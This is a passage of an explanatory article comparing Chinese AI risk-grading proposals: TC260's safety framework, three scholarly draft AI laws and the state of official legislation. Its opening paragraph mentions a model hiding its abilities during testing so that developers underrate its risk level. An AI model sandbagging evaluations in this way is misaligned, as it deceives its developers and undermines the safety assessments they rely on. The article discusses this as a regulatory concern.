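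The level of intelligence is the only one of the Framework's three factors that clearly applies at that stage. It is also the factor that a model can distort by hiding its abilities during testing, which would lead its developer to underrate its intelligence and perhaps give it too low a risk level. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. In its principle on loss of control, it calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. The principle does not tie these measures to a level of risk.

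The registration proposal in version 1.0 is a better starting point for general-purpose models, because regulators can apply a threshold for computing and reasoning capacity without specifying a scenario. They could set a minimum level based on the model's capability, then raise it depending on the application. They would need to set the threshold, which TC260 left blank, and test for it in ways that a model could not easily game.

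### Does any duty follow from a level?

So far, none of the five levels creates a legal duty. A hospital that grades its scan reader as "major" does not have to file it, hire an auditor or tell a regulator, and it faces no fine for failing to grade it. Its existing duties depend on other factors, such as the importance of its data or a service's influence on the public. Even if the draft is finalized, it will probably be a recommended standard, like the one for data.

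The levels can still affect companies indirectly. Wen says regulators can use version 3.0 as a yardstick to judge a company, and that higher risks should bring stricter safety measures. China Briefing expects state-owned enterprises to include the standard in their tenders, and thinks regulators may later attach filing, assessment or licensing requirements to the higher levels. Sector regulators must already write graded rules under Article 16 of the Generative AI Measures, and could put these requirements there.

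Guidance has quickly become obligation before. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 drafted a plan for AI standards four months after version 1.0, and that standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect by the following autumn. But separate CAC rules made labelling compulsory, and the CAC has issued no rule requiring companies to grade their AI applications.

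## How would scholars' draft AI laws attach duties to grades?

Three groups of Chinese academics have written draft AI laws that would give grades the legal force that TC260's levels lack. None of the drafts has official status. Officials build on some such proposals and let others lapse. According to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), scholars drafted a personal information law at a government office's request in 2005, but the project stalled for years. Little of their text survives in the law that took effect in 2021.

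### The Model Law and its negative list

A team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published the *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* in August 2023 (English version, DigiChina, 2023). Article 23 creates a "negative list" of AI products and services. A company needs a permit to develop or offer anything on the list, while services outside it only require filing.

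Under the Model Law, a new National AI Office would lead the drafting of the list and update it regularly. The office would consider how important the AI is to economic and social development, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used it. Article 21 of the Data Security Law sets the same two tests for data in almost the same words, though the Model Law replaces leaks with attacks and adds harm to the economic order. The Model Law follows the data law's wording more closely than the Generative AI Measures or TC260's Framework does.

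The borrowed test suits data better than AI. Data usually cause harm when somebody steals, alters or misuses them, but an AI system can cause harm while working as its developer intended. The hospital's scan reader could miss a tumour without anybody attacking it or using it illegally. Under a literal reading of Article 23, the office would not count that harm when deciding whether diagnostic software belongs on the list.

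The list works much like the data law's catalogues, since an authority names the items in the upper tier and companies can look them up. It avoids two weaknesses of the catalogues. One national body leads the work, instead of each ministry and region writing its own catalogue, and that body must publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect. But the drafters did not say what the list should contain. In DigiChina's forum, Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI argues that the balance between innovation and safety will depend on what regulators put on the list.

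Companies would face heavier duties for listed AI than for important data. A company can hold important data without a permit, but it would need one before starting to develop a listed AI product. The applicant must be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, so a foreign developer would need a Chinese subsidiary. The applicant must also have specialist staff, a quality-management system and an emergency plan. The office has 10 working days for a first check and 45 days to decide, with a possible 10-day extension. If changes to the technology, its use or its users alter the risk, the company must apply again.

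A company with a permit must keep technical documents and assess safety. When it offers a listed service, it must also make sure that a person can take over from the AI at any time. The fine for working without a permit is up to 4 per cent of the previous year's revenue.

Providers of unlisted AI must file within 10 working days of launch, and the authority has 30 working days to issue a number. Both periods match those in the 2022 algorithm rules. Developers of foundation models, on which other companies build products, have further duties whether or not their models are listed. These include setting up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders.

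The team released version 2.0 in April 2024 and version 3.0 in March 2025, according to a Legal Daily report (2025). Zhou Hui explains the second version in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a collection of short essays by legal scholars. Unlisted services must file only if they have more than a certain number of users, and companies that only do research and development outside the list don't have to file. Zhou says the drafters wanted to avoid unclear grading criteria, which would make it harder for companies to plan and raise their compliance costs. They therefore chose a list and a user count over a longer scale of grades.

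*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, keeps permits and registration. It adds a "safe harbor" from some liability for generative AI and a procedure for checking whether laws still suit the technology.

### "Critical AI" in the 2024 draft

In March 2024, seven scholars from six universities and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, including Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, published a second draft. It is available in English as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*.

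Article 61 grades AI by its importance to economic and social development and by the harm it may cause to national security, the public interest, or the rights of individuals and organisations. These are again the data law's two tests, but the drafters removed the condition that somebody must first attack or misuse the AI, so the harm from an AI missing a tumour would count. Each field's regulators would write the grading standards and adjust them as technology and uses change.

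The draft attaches special duties to only one grade, "critical AI", which covers:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, the networks and systems on which sectors such as power and finance depend
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use
- other cases set by law

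The authorities would decide and announce which AI is critical, and providers would then have seven working days to register. Developers and providers would have to set up a dedicated security body, name a responsible person, assess risks at least once a year, disclose risks to users and prepare an emergency plan. Providers would also face stricter liability, since they would have to pay for damage caused by critical AI unless they could prove they were not at fault.

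These duties closely follow the rules for critical information infrastructure. China's 2021 regulations require operators to plan, build and use security measures together with the infrastructure. They also require a dedicated security body, yearly risk assessments, a preference for secure and trustworthy suppliers, and reports of mergers and dissolutions. Articles 51 to 57 of the draft contain all these duties. The Chinese terms for critical AI and critical infrastructure also share the word 关键 ("critical").

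Core data are a less likely model for critical AI systems, because they concern the interests of the state and the wider public. Under the 2024 draft, a serious effect on individuals' lives or freedom is enough to make an AI system critical.

That criterion is closer to the EU AI Act, which places strict duties on "high-risk" systems because they could affect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act also sets extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", much as the draft singles out large foundation models. Cheng Ying, one of the seven drafters, discusses both parts of the Act in the 2024 essay collection and recommends that China also concentrate its rules on high-risk AI and foundation models. The draft therefore seems to combine a grading test from the data law, duties from the infrastructure rules and criteria similar to the EU's.

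Zhang and colleagues leave the threshold for foundation models blank. They also exclude free and open-source AI from the whole law, so a developer could apparently avoid the critical tier by releasing a very large model for free.

The Model Law and the 2024 draft each have one upper tier with special duties, so their tiers differ less than Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suggest when they contrast the Model Law's centralised, precautionary approach with the 2024 draft's "flexible, tiered system". Several of these scholars helped write version 3.0 of the Model Law. The drafts differ mainly in timing. The Model Law requires permission before work on listed AI begins, while the 2024 draft relies on registration and continuing supervision unless another law requires a licence.

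### The Zhejiang draft and the problem of mismatch

Four institutes and schools connected with Zhejiang University published the third draft in autumn 2026, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). Version 1.0 has 99 articles, down from 174 in the first manuscript. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads one of the institutes, explained the draft's approach in an interview for Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026).

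Sun argues that, however powerful a system is, the danger comes from a mismatch between what it can do, how reliable its judgement is and what people ask it to do. The draft grades these three separately.

| | What counts | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to act (能) | Autonomy, reach of decisions, access to tools, ability to run continuously and to change its surroundings | Assisted processing, limited automation, high automation, autonomous execution |
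| Cognitive maturity (智) | Accuracy, well-judged confidence, handling of unusual inputs, explainability, security, human takeover | Basic, general, higher, highly controlled |
| Task (事) | Interests at stake, likelihood and severity of harm, number and vulnerability of people affected, reversibility, access to redress | Low, general or high impact |

The three scales allow 48 combinations. A system that can act without pause but cannot reliably notice when something is wrong might be acceptable for sorting holiday photos and unacceptable for running a ventilator. Sun argues that a fixed category would not show this difference, because it does not compare the system's abilities with its task.

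The draft presumes that some tasks have a high impact, including those that affect health, liberty, education, employment, social security, law enforcement or public safety. It also bans some uses, whatever their grade. The EU AI Act similarly prohibits some practices and treats many uses in the same fields as high-risk.

Sun uses medical imaging as an example. AI can analyse large numbers of scans and pathology records quickly, but its reasoning is limited in difficult cases. Hospitals should therefore assign it work according to difficulty and not leave it to handle the hardest cases alone. If a system performs poorly, Sun would move it to simpler work instead of scrapping it.

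The hospital's scan reader illustrates this, again with invented numbers. Its 400 cancer cases a year might include 360 common tumours and 40 rare ones. If the system misses 6 of the common tumours and 14 of the rare ones, it misses 5 per cent overall, but under 2 per cent of the common tumours and 35 per cent of the rare ones. The hospital could let it handle common tumours with light checking and send every suspected rare case to a specialist.

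The draft's task scale would not separate these two uses, because both affect health and are therefore presumed to have a high impact. Only the cognitive maturity rating could separate them, since the draft assesses maturity for a particular purpose. The same software could rank as "higher" for common tumours and "basic" for rare ones. The hospital would also need to recognise a difficult scan before deciding who should read it, but a rare tumour may look ordinary until a specialist examines it.

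By comparison, the 2024 draft would probably classify the system as critical AI for both uses and impose the same duties. Under the Model Law, its treatment would depend on whether the negative list included diagnostic software.

The Zhejiang draft requires an assessment of fit for each version, purpose and environment, and a new one when the system or task changes. Sun did not say in the interview whether developers, users or regulators would carry out these assessments. Entry requirements, duties and liability would vary by level. But Sun acknowledged that the drafters still need to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how a finding would affect liability under existing law. Until they do, a company could not tell from the three scales whether it may launch a product.

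### Lists or case-by-case assessment?

The argument for a list is that companies can read it before they invest, and the argument against it is that AI changes faster than regulators can revise the list. Zhang Xinyu's 2025 paper on negative lists for AI, *人工智能负面清单管理模式的功能定位和实现路径*, describes this as a conflict between uncertain risks and the need for predictable law. Regulators who list a product too early may burden a harmless technology, but if they wait for evidence, people may already have suffered harm.

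Xu Wei and Zhang Limei raise a similar objection to the EU AI Act in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024). They argue that the Act's tiers are too static for systems that keep changing and carry different risks in different settings. Driverless cars, for example, may deserve a high-risk label now, but better technology and roads could make them much safer, and keeping the label would then hold back their use. Xu and Zhang would instead grade each use by its audience, technical maturity, probability of accidents, reach and possible harm, and revise the grade over time.

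They also warn that the Act's ban on subliminal influence, read strictly, could cover ordinary personalised recommendations. This warning is less convincing, because the ban applies only to techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Act is also less static than they suggest, since the European Commission can amend its list of high-risk uses. But their example of driverless cars is a good reason to review any list regularly.

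Case-by-case assessment avoids outdated labels but creates more work. A supplier that sold its scan reader to 300 hospitals and updated it five times a year could need up to 1,500 assessments a year if each hospital counted as a separate environment. A large company could handle this work more easily than a small one. Scholars interviewed by Caixin nevertheless say the Zhejiang draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Whether the draft would reduce those burdens depends largely on how often companies must repeat the assessment and whether one assessment can cover many similar customers.

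The Zhejiang draft is partly case by case, but companies can see from its list of presumed high-impact tasks where to expect close supervision. This seems a workable compromise if regulators concentrate detailed assessments on those tasks. It still requires a reliable test of cognitive maturity.

Other scholars disagree about whether a single law should set these duties. Xu and Zhang report that Ding Xiaodong prefers to start with rules for particular fields and uses, while Zhang Linghan supports a unified law. Xu and Zhang themselves want a general law with detailed rules for each field. They think China's existing rules grade algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI separately, with too little detail on how to grade them. Wang Yi, in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), also wants a single law that combines grading with attention to context. Wang notes the criticism that the EU's strict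 tiers make innovation harder for small and medium-sized companies.

Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same academy as Zhou Hui, favours regulating individual sectors first. In an interview with Legal Daily, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi argues that AI's uses differ so much that an early general law might contain little beyond broad principles. An English version of the interview, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), adds that court cases and local pilots can provide experience for a later national law. Sector rules can be more precise, but the slow progress on data catalogues shows that some regulators may take years to write them.

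### Progress towards an official law

The State Council said in its 2023 legislative plan that it would prepare a draft AI law for the national legislature. Xu and Zhang point out that the legislature's own plan, published that September, did not mention an AI law, although the State Council included one in its plan again in 2024.

The State Council and the legislature both included AI in their 2026 plans, published on 11 May. According to Legal Daily, the State Council's plan calls for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. Under the legislature's plan, the relevant bodies are to research and draft such legislation, but no date is set for any review. The passages quoted from the two plans do not mention grading.

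Local legislation has gone further. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state-run news weekly Liaowang, reports that regulations passed by Shenzhen and Shanghai in 2022 require assessments before launch and risk warnings for high-risk AI. For medium- and low-risk AI, they rely on disclosure before launch and controls afterwards. Newer local drafts keep this division and base grading standards mainly on the risks of each application. A Hangzhou planning official told the magazine that the level of supervision should depend on the use, the system's intelligence and a prior risk assessment, and should change over time.

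The Zhejiang team did research for two of Hangzhou's draft regulations while writing its AI law, according to Red Star News. The team's ideas could therefore influence local rules before any national law.

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said China would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang gave no date for a draft and did not say whether the law would use grades. China had no national AI law at the time.
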